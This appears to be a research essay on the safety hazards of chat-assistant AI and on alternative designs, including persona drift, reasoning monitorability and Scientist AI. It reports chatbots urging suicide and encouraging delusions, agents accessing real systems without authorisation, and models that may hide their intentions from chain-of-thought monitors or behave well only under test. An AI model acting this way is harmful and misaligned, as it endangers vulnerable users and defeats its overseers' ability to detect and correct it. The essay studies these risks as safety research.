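An agreeable chatbot can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) collected cases from November 2024 to July 2025. In one, ChatGPT convinced a woman with a severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and she should stop taking her medication. When a psychiatrist tested ten popular chatbots by posing as a desperate 14-year-old boy, several urged him to kill himself.

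These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. The collection is anecdotal, as its compilers acknowledge, and it mixes cases involving real users with researchers' tests. Many of the worst examples came from role-playing characters on Character.AI rather than from general-purpose assistants. The compilers also thought that a chatbot's readiness to validate people made it a good source of support for everyday stress, so removing that trait entirely would make it less useful for that purpose.

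### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) offers a partial explanation of why an assistant that usually behaves well can go wrong in such conversations. The researchers looked for a way to measure how far a model had moved from its usual character, using three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues asked each of three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, so they averaged the lists for each role and compared the averages. In all three models, the roles differed most along a line with ghosts, bards and similar characters at one end and reviewers, consultants and analysts at the other. The ordinary assistant was very close to the consultants' end. They subtracted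 the average for all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

Other AI models then played users in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation, the user believed they were awakening a conscious AI, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real".

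The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but it was a poor predictor of how far the model had just moved. A few practical questions could return a model to the assistant character. After Qwen had played a broker of illegal financial information, a run of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its usual range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the trials. This is more encouraging than Chen's finding that a model's invitation to dependence could survive a series of neutral messages, though the two studies measured different things.

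Distance from the usual assistant character also predicted harmful responses, but only moderately. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, asked it an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. When the model was close to the assistant character, it very rarely complied. Further away, compliance depended on the role. The demon complied more often than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

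To limit the drift, they used a method called activation capping. If *h* is the model's internal activity, *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest reading they allow, the rule is:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current reading along the axis. The method changes *h* only when this reading is below τ. If τ is 5 and *v* has length 1, for example, a reading of 7 stays the same and a reading of 3 is raised to 5.

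In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent when prompts assigned the model a villainous role. It caused no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary. Before capping, those prompts worked 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so more than a quarter would still succeed with capping. When the researchers replayed that conversation with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion.

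These findings come from simulated users and fairly small models that did not use step-by-step reasoning. If they also hold for the leading assistants, they count both for and against the design. The assistant character makes harmful answers less likely, but training does not reliably keep a model in that character. The model can drift out of it during some conversations, including those with people who most need a steady reply. A system that did not converse would rarely face such conversations, but it would need another way to keep its behaviour within bounds.

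Drift can also occur without a human user. Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves on controversial topics, and each model settled into its own pattern. They also cite Anthropic's report that over 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. Companies that run teams of agents will therefore have to check how the assistant character behaves when it talks mostly to other AIs.

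### Hazards that a redesign might not remove

Developers can also damage the assistant's character by accident when they train a model for a narrow task, as happened with the models trained on insecure code. Lu and colleagues cite research on "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that developers can use to detect such damage and perhaps prevent it during training.

If one character does every task, a fault in one may spread to the others. Separate tools might contain the damage if each had its own model. But if the persona selection model is right, malicious characters come from pretraining, and a new design built on the same base models would inherit them.

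Some of the most serious recent failures had little to do with chatting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

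Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The same thing could happen with a model that had no chat window.

| Layer | Hazard | Evidence | Would a redesign remove it? |
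|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | One confident answer hides the alternatives | An argument by Ghosh and colleagues from other studies | Probably, if users saw several answers |
| Interface and character | A vulnerable user comes to harm | Case reports and simulations, with no reliable rate | Largely, if the system did not converse |
| Dialogue format | The model confuses one person's authority with another's | Tests of 26 models with several users | Partly, with separate roles and new training |
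| Character | Flattery | Comparison of 11 models, and two experiments | Partly, because approval could still shape training |
| Character | Drift away from safe behaviour | Three open models tested by Lu and colleagues | Yes for this form, but the replacement needs its own limits |
| Character and base model | Narrow training causes wider misbehaviour | Repeated experiments, with a disputed explanation | Unclear |
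| Service | One flaw affects many kinds of work | Mostly reasoning, with little measurement | Partly, if separate tools used separate models |
| Any capable model | Agents take unauthorised actions | Incidents during security tests | No |

### What the design has in its favour

A chat assistant produces answers that people can read, so a user or researcher can notice a strange reply without special equipment. This is an advantage over a system that passes strings of numbers to other programs, but a smaller one once the assistant acts for hours and nobody reads most of what it writes. Automated review can help. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found no further cases as serious as the four already known, but an earlier, narrower search had missed one of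 those four.

Developers can also attach refusals and rules to the assistant character. When Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions without assigning a role, their models gave harmful answers only 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. The dialogue format lets a developer rank the company's instructions above a user's. A system without a character or roles would need other ways to refuse harmful requests and rank instructions.

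Companies have tested chat assistants for years and know many of the ways they fail. A new design would start with far less evidence, and its unknown flaws could be worse than the chat assistant's known ones. This is a good reason to test a replacement before adopting it widely, but the same argument could be made for whichever design happened to come first.

### How long will models' reasoning stay readable?

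Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer or act. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word, so a long calculation has to pass through the text it writes. A second model can read that text and raise an alarm if, for example, an agent plans to cheat on a test. After a hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, OpenAI said this kind of monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

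Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring a model's reasoning to work. The model must need to write its reasoning down, people must be able to understand it, and it must match the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must reveal more than watching the model's actions alone.

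By autumn 2026 several of these conditions were weakening. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra was also better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning revealed. A model would need that ability to deceive a monitor deliberately, though having it doesn't mean Astra hides anything. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

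Changes in how models compute could make their reasoning harder to monitor. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped transformer", which runs its internal steps repeatedly before producing the next piece of text, so more of the reasoning can happen without being written down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Training can also hide reasoning without any change to the architecture. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of the text and still act on them.

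Developers can reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training largely restored monitoring in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to follow. The training also helped monitors predict the behaviour of undegraded models. But it works on written reasoning, so it might not help much if a future model did its important reasoning without writing it down. A company may also accept less readable reasoning in exchange for a more capable model, as Astra's release shows.

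Users see little of this reasoning. As of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries, while Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Companies have some good reasons to withhold the full text, since competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. But without it, outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' own tests. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reported a full set of measures for the five conditions, although each measure was reported by at least one developer.

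Readable reasoning is also a weaker argument for the chat assistant than it seems, because an agent that never chats can write down its reasoning too, and Astra became harder to monitor even though people use it as a chat assistant. Even with the chat assistant design, reasoning will stay readable only if developers choose architectures and training methods that preserve it.

### What outside reviewers concluded

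The most detailed public test of a company's overall safety case concerns Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely to result from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment would probably have been detected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes or if their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow.

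In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

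The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues reported no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. They assessed particular models and safeguards, so their findings don't show that another design would be safer. But the findings do weaken the argument that years of work on chat assistants have made the design safe. If the main protection is that the models have limited capabilities, that protection will disappear as they improve.

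In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had much more access to unpublished information for this review.

### What would count as understanding?

Understanding a harm that happens fairly often would mean knowing its rate among real users. If a fraction *p* of conversations cause the harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers would therefore need about 3 million conversations without a case to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million. Even at one in a million, if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, about 1,200 people would be harmed every week.

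AI companies have enough conversations to measure how often harm occurs, but the harm is hard to recognise because a transcript may not show, for example, whether someone stopped taking their medication. To detect such harm, researchers would have to follow consenting users over time and compare them with similar people who used a different kind of system or none.

Hidden misalignment is harder to study, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Researchers could usefully check their detection methods by training models with known hidden faults, mixing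 them with ordinary models and seeing how many an independent team could find. If a method missed half of the planted faults, finding none in a new model would be poor evidence that it had none.

Neither kind of evidence would show how much of the danger comes from the chat assistant design. To find that out, researchers would need to build a chat assistant and a system with a different design from the same base model, and give them the same work. They could then compare how often each system misled its users, exceeded its permissions or concealed a mistake, and how often people noticed. The comparison would be fair only if both systems had received similar amounts of training and safety work, and so far chat assistants have received far more of both.

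## Alternative designs and what stands in the way of each

Alternatives to the chat assistant range from the same assistant with a different character to a model that only makes predictions. To see how they differ, suppose a doctor has offered a blood thinner to a 70-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. Among 1,000 patients like her, 40 would have a stroke within a year without the drug and 15 with it, but 10 would have serious bleeding without the drug and 25 with it. (These figures are invented.) If she asked a chat assistant today, it would probably explain the risks in a few friendly paragraphs and might suggest what to do.

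### A different character

The smallest change would keep the chat window and alter how the assistant behaves. Suppose the woman has stopped taking the drug and asks the assistant to write a message telling her doctor that she still takes it. An obedient assistant would write the message unless a rule forbade it, while an ethical one would refuse to write the lie and might offer to help her explain why she stopped.

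Obedient and ethical AIs both carry risks when they have more power. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who is planning a coup and orders an AI to build a regiment loyal only to him. An obedient AI does it if no rule forbids it. They also imagine an ethical AI that sabotages a military operation it reasonably believes is unjust, after which the government replaces it with a competitor's purely obedient model. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that a good character might work better alongside clear rules that the public has had a chance to test.

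They also suggest that some characters would be safe even if training only partly succeeded, because the assistant would have several independent safety traits, such as honesty and deference to humans. If three traits each had a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1 percent. But the same training produces all three, so one fault could weaken them together, and the chance of all three failing could be as high as 10 percent.

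Anthropic and OpenAI already publish documents describing the character they want their models to have. Experiments by Tice and colleagues showed that a developer can shift a small model's choices with little extra training. MacAskill and Davidson add that alignment researchers have told them good character training helps models behave well in new situations, but they give no measurements. Whatever character a model has, users can still get around it by splitting a forbidden task into innocent parts or retraining an open model.

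An assistant could also ask more questions and give fewer answers. It might begin by asking the woman whether she is more afraid of a stroke or of bleeding. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, reviews several assistants of this kind. In a study of 94 university students, those whose assistant asked Socratic questions did better on their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking. This is encouraging, although a worried patient might be less willing to answer questions than a student doing coursework.

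Another option is to make the assistant's speech less human-like, which is meant to reduce attachment and dependence. The assistant would write "Estimated stroke risk without the drug: 4 percent a year" and would not claim to understand how the woman feels. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue that even the words "I" and "me" help create the illusion of a conversation partner. The new style would not make the 4 percent estimate more accurate, and an impersonal tone might lead people to trust it too much. A company could also lose customers. In a healthcare study that Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues cite, some groups of users liked a chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again, when it played a peer rather than an expert. Marks and colleagues did not know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like, so it is unclear whether the new style would change anything besides the wording.

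### Several voices

A company could also replace the single voice with several. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues present a mock-up in which a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher all answer the same question, and the user can adjust how many voices there are and how much they differ. One voice might tell the woman about the 25 strokes the drug would prevent, and another about the 15 extra cases of bleeding. The design deliberately leaves her to weigh these herself, because a single confident answer can hide the alternatives.

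This design changes the interface and the character but can leave the dialogue format and the general-purpose service alone. It costs little because one model can play every part. But several studies in the same review suggest that one model may not provide enough variety. In one, post-training had reduced the variety of models' answers by roughly half. In another, models simulated 277 professional philosophers, and the simulated philosophers agreed on questions where the real ones disagree. On creativity tests, a group of AI agents that discussed a problem in different roles did better than one agent that took on the roles in turn.

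If the model had learned a wrong figure for the risk of bleeding, all four voices might repeat it, and their agreement would make the error more convincing. A system called modular pluralism is designed to avoid this by having a large model draw on smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. This design costs more, and the smaller models could still share a factual mistake.

Several AI agents together can also put pressure on people. Song and colleagues found that a group of agents changed people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Younger and less educated people were more susceptible. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues count this partly in favour of their design, but a larger change in opinion doesn't show that people thought more carefully.

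The paper reviews other research and includes no user tests of the mock-up. Most studies of more varied AI answers have relied on automated scores or expert ratings. Nobody yet knows whether people would still read the Skeptic after a month or learn to skip it.

### Tools with controls, and services in parts

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues would prefer many AI systems not to converse at all. They suggest sliders, simulations, rule editors and structured forms, with natural language as an optional extra. The woman might see the four risk figures on a screen, with a slider for how bad she considers a serious bleed compared with a stroke. If a bleed is *w* times as bad as a stroke, the drug is worth taking when

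25 > 15*w*

that is, when *w* is below about 1.7. By moving the slider she would discover that the drug is the better choice unless she thinks a bleed is much worse than a stroke. A chat assistant's recommendation also depends on some such weighting, but she might never learn what it was.

A tool like this changes the interface and the service, and it needs no character. It has little opportunity to flatter her or become her confidant, but it can still be wrong. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues say non-conversational systems avoid the opacity of language models, which is true if a simple formula supplies the figures but not if a language model does. The tool also can't account for anything it has no control for. If the woman often falls, which makes bleeding more dangerous, she could mention it to a chat assistant, but a tool with one slider gives her no way to enter it.

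Such tools already exist, some of them from companies best known for chat. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude Design, where people edit a generated design directly, and Google's NotebookLM, which works from and cites documents the user supplies. OpenAI's Decisions API gives developers answers without a conversation. Companies can therefore build and sell such tools while keeping their assistants, but these examples don't show that the tools are safer.

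The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more ambitious version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become extremely capable as a collection of services, each with a limited job, without anyone building a single agent that pursues broad goals. Some services would help develop new ones. In the woman's case, one service could extract facts from her medical records, a second estimate her risks, a third check for drug interactions and a fourth explain the results.

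A hospital could test each service separately and replace one that performed badly. This should make the hospital less dependent on one vendor. It should also limit the damage from a single flaw, unless the services share a base model. But dividing the work creates more places for mistakes. Suppose each of the four services is right 98 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. The final answer would then be right only about 92 percent of the time.

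Connectors already let assistants call on separate services, but unlike in Drexler's proposal, one general-purpose assistant usually decides which of them to use.

### A predictor without goals

The design furthest from the chat assistant is Scientist AI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. Its main component, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The woman's doctor could ask for the probability that she will have a stroke within a year if she takes the drug and if she doesn't, and the Predictor would return two numbers. It would have no name or personality and no memory of earlier questions.

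*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger of current models to both stages of training, either of which could give a model goals that nobody intended. Pretraining may pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and post-training rewards a model for how its answers affect the people who judge them.

To prevent imitation, they would label the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts, and almost everything else would become a record that somebody made a claim. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe, which is evidence only that the company said so. If a manufacturer says its blood thinner is safe, the Predictor has to treat "the drug is safe" as one possible explanation for that statement and estimate its probability from all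 the evidence. The aim of training is to make the Predictor's answer *Q* match a standard probability:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context of the question, *D* is the labelled data and *P*₀ is the set of beliefs it starts with.

To avoid the second problem, developers would never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. They also could not choose between two versions by which did better in use. If the woman had a stroke, developers could add that to the data for a later model, but only as one more observation.

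A prediction can still affect what it predicts. Suppose the woman asks how likely she is to keep taking her pills, and a higher number would encourage her, so that if the Predictor tells her *q*, her real chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5*q*. The only answer that remains correct after she hears it is 60 percent, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. In other cases, several answers could each remain correct after being given. Ordinary software outside the Predictor would then choose among them by published rules, such as preferring the answer with the lowest risk of harm.

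The same software would contain a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it would check how much the answer would raise the probability *p* of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withhold it if the rise was too large. The rise is measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An increase from 1 to 2 percent counts as 0.70, while one from 50 to 51 percent counts as 0.04, so the guardrail is especially sensitive to rare harms. The design also relies on silence being the cautious choice, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. If the woman were describing the symptoms of a stroke, she could die because the software withheld an answer.

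Their main theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups by how far each is from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

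They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might gradually harm 100 people by giving each of them 100 risky replies, and the guardrail would have to approve all 10,000. If 1 percent of Predictors would wrongly approve any given reply, and the errors were independent, the share that would approve every reply would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small mainly because the example does assume it. A Predictor that failed to recognise gradual manipulation could make all 10,000 errors because of that one misunderstanding.

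Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. Experiments could prove that an estimate of *R* is too low, but not that it is right. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the Predictor. LawZero's announcement said the work showed no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which goes further than the paper. Its accuracy results hold only as data and computing power grow without limit, and a guardrail that withholds answers makes the system less useful.

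As of late 2026, Scientist AI has a detailed theory but no public product. Bengio and colleagues describe what the data labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it, and they leave experimental tests to future work. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Nvidia had donated computing resources to LawZero in July.

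Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. It would estimate the chance that an action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. This would leave the chat assistant in place and might make companies less inclined to replace it. A LawZero employee quoted in The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* thought the work might eventually lead to a completely new model that could compete with ChatGPT and Claude. Even the guardrail may need a very large model, since Bengio thinks it must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors (TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*).

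### Will people turn tools into agents?

The main objection to tools and predictors is that people will turn them into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent saves people the trouble of acting on advice, and it can learn faster by choosing what to try next. Companies selling agents should therefore do better than companies selling tools.

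Turning a predictor into a system that pursues a goal might take very little code. A program could list possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and carry out the most promising one. A clinic that earns money from operations could use such a program to find the message most likely to persuade a patient to have surgery. The clinic's system as a whole would have a goal even though the predictor inside it had none.

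Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents this way. They reply that the goal would at least be in code that others can inspect, whereas a goal acquired in training is hidden among a model's parameters. The guardrail could also check each proposed action. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor could forecast the consequences. Both safeguards help only if the operator accepts inspection and keeps the guardrail on, and the clinic might do neither. Many individually acceptable actions could also add up to serious harm, a problem that Bengio and colleagues have not solved.

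LawZero also treats agency as something that varies in degree with intelligence, goals and the means to act, and it tries to limit only the goals and the means. In the same way, a hospital could let an AI read patients' records but not order drugs. Drexler argued that a set of limited services could provide what customers want from a general agent, including help with tasks that require planning.

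The market evidence is mixed. OpenAI is promoting agents heavily, and its dots act before anyone asks. But its Decisions API leaves the next step to the developer's program. Doctors who are legally responsible for a treatment also have good reason to want a tool that leaves the decision to them. Demand for tools will probably last longest where someone is held responsible for mistakes.

The objection also applies to chat assistants, which began by answering questions and now write software and request refunds. It is a good reason to expect that companies will build agents whatever design they start from, so it gives little reason to prefer the chat assistant.

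### Which obstacles are lock-in?

Lock-in keeps an alternative design out only if people would choose that design over the chat assistant without their existing habits and investments. Many of these alternatives are less convenient, and others are unproven.

| Design | Layers it changes | Mechanism that obstructs it most | Is lock-in the main reason it has not spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter obedience or firmer ethics | Character | Habit, through users' expectations | No, companies can already choose either |
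| Less human-like speech | Character | Training | No, it is unproven and many users prefer warmth |
| Several voices | Interface and character | Habit | No, it is unproven and takes more effort to use |
| Task tools | Interface, character and service | Habit | Mostly no, they are less useful for open-ended questions |
| Modular services | Dialogue format and service | Complementary investments | Partly |
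| Scientist AI as a replacement | All four | Training | Not yet, because it is unproven |

An assistant's character is the easiest part of the design to change now. Changing it could become harder, because MacAskill and Davidson expect employees to resist departing from past practice, and each generation of AI will help develop the next. Making an assistant's speech less human-like is harder, but it would have been difficult to train the first assistant to speak that way too. Wanting a warm assistant is a preference and doesn't make it difficult for a user to switch to another design.

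Habit puts task tools at some disadvantage. Someone with a chat window already open may never look for a separate tool to compare the risks of a blood thinner. Chat can also absorb a separate interface, as happened with ChatGPT's canvas. But a specialised tool can survive without winning over the whole market, because people can use it for one job and keep their assistant for everything else.

The obstacles to modular services are the best current evidence for the lock-in thesis. A hospital that wanted four separate services would need compatible record formats, contracts that settled who was liable for errors, and staff trained to use all four. A company that made only one of the services, such as a risk estimator, would have few customers until other companies supplied the rest, so each might wait for the others. Shared connectors and AI that rewrites software make these obstacles easier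 to overcome. General-purpose models also benefit from economies of scale, but that advantage doesn't depend on using them as chat assistants.

Scientist AI would be the most expensive design to adopt as a replacement. The other designs can all use existing base models, but Bengio and colleagues want to train Scientist AI's Predictor without starting from a language model. Developers would also need new data, new training methods and years of testing.

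That expense could eventually lock Scientist AI out, but for now a company could refuse to pay just because it doubts the design will work. As in Cowan's model, the danger is that people abandon a good option because they have learned too little about it. Public funding reduces this danger by paying for research that AI companies might not fund. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a cheaper first experiment, retraining an existing language model with labelled data and the new objective. The model might keep some of the human drives it had already learned, so a disappointing result would not show that a Predictor trained from scratch would fail. A good result would make it harder for companies to justify refusing because of doubt alone.

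## How to keep a safer redesign possible

Keeping an alternative like Scientist AI available means paying for something the world may never need. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why new technologies often force this kind of choice. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

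One of his examples was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could foresee how it would pollute the air. By 1980 people knew about the pollution, but much of the economy depended on cars. For the chat assistant, the dilemma would mean that people stop being willing to replace the design (at *t*₁) before they have good evidence of its flaws (at *t*₂).

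### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge advised people choosing a new technology to expect mistakes and make decisions they could correct. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem, because he believed people cannot even list everything that might happen, let alone give each outcome a probability. The philosopher Croy quotes his definition of an easily corrected decision in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). People must be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake must do little damage, which they can undo quickly and at little expense.

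*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes Collingridge's advice to keep several options open and, when the cost of a remedy is unknown, to prefer options with low fixed costs, because abandoning those wastes less money. Collingridge also identified signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

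Some problems with the chat assistant design would be easier to correct than others. A company can rewrite the instructions that shape an assistant's manner in an afternoon. Pretraining a large model takes far more time and money, though developers can use the resulting base model for many designs. Users' habits are also hard to change, because nobody can order a billion people to use AI differently. Hidden misalignment may be the hardest mistake to correct, because researchers have no reliable way to discover it quickly.

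### How strong is the dilemma?

Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge acknowledged. Croy objected that nobody can estimate this cost early on either. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Developers also need some idea of how frequent and severe their mistakes will be before they can decide how much to spend on correcting them. A less flexible path may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy made the more modest recommendation that when people know very little, they should develop varied options and make sure some are easy to correct.

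Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". They also criticise the idea that control is imposed by outsiders on a finished technology, since researchers can shape a technology during development. AI companies do this whenever they decide what character to train.

History is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up, partly because scientists understood many of the pollutants even when the engines were new. Societies have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies that are hard to define, which the article says include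 AI. The harms from a chat assistant's flattery and from emotional dependence on it are heavily shaped by how people respond, so they may be harder to control than exhaust fumes. Cleaning up later also works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### What an alternative is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it might be worth paying to keep an alternative available. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the chat assistant design will prove unsafe. Keeping an unsafe design would cost society 100, and switching to another would cost 60. If somebody has kept a working alternative alive, switching would cost only 20. The expected costs are:

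without an alternative: 0.2 × 60 = 12

with an alternative: 0.2 × 20 = 4

The alternative is therefore worth up to 8. If the chance of a flaw is 5 percent, the expected cost is 3 without the alternative and 1 with it, so the alternative is worth up to 2. This partly answers Croy's objection, because people don't have to agree on the exact probability. If an alternative costs 2 to maintain, it is worth having for anyone who thinks the chance of a flaw is above 5 percent.

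These figures hold only if researchers find the flaw. If they found it only half the time, society would lose the full 100 in the other half, with or without an alternative, so the alternative would be worth 4 instead of 8. So safety research and work on alternatives each make the other more valuable.

If switching without an alternative cost 120 instead, people would keep the design even after discovering it was unsafe, because replacing it would cost more than the harm it does. The expected cost would then be 0.2 × 100, or 20. An alternative that reduced the switching cost to 20 would be worth 16, twice as much as before. But a half-finished alternative that reduced it only to 105 would be worth nothing, because people still wouldn't switch.

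The company that decides whether to switch may also bear only part of the harm. Suppose it would bear 30 of the 100 but pay the whole cost of switching. If switching cost 60, it would keep the unsafe design. If an alternative were available, switching would cost 20 and the company would switch. The alternative would reduce society's expected cost from 20 to 4, but the company's only from 6 to 4. The company would therefore pay at most 2 for something worth 16 to society, even if it believed every number in the calculation. This gap is a good argument for public funding.

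### When changing early is the mistake

Keeping an alternative available without adopting it can make sense because the new design could have flaws too. Suppose switching today would cost 10, with a 10 percent chance that people would have to switch back at a cost of 60. On average, switching today would then cost 16, waiting without an alternative would cost 12, and keeping the chat assistant while spending 5 on an alternative would cost 9.

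Strong evidence against the current design would make switching now the better choice. At a 90 percent chance of a flaw, waiting would cost 23, including the 5 spent on the alternative, compared with 16 for switching today. Any harm people suffer during the wait would also favour switching sooner.

A 10 percent chance of regret may be too low an estimate for a hasty redesign. A new design could lose some of today's safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests, without anyone noticing, particularly if the old tests no longer worked. Critics of nuclear retrofits had a similar worry about the earthquake supports on pipes.

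Developers can reduce this risk by changing one layer at a time and keeping the old version ready, as Google did when it introduced Rust. However, Genus and Stirling acknowledge that Collingridge's preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems that need large and urgent changes. For example, if the main flaw were using one general-purpose system for everything, gradually improving how that system interacts with people would not fix the flaw.

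### Keeping alternatives usable

Funding is the most direct measure, because it lets people learn about an alternative design before they give up on it. The money has to produce working products, because a design that exists only in a paper does little to make switching easier. A tutoring tool that a few hundred schools use every day would give developers trained staff, a safety record and customers who could say what was wrong with it. Several modest projects would be safer than one large one. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as favouring policies that preserve alternatives over attempts to pick a winner.

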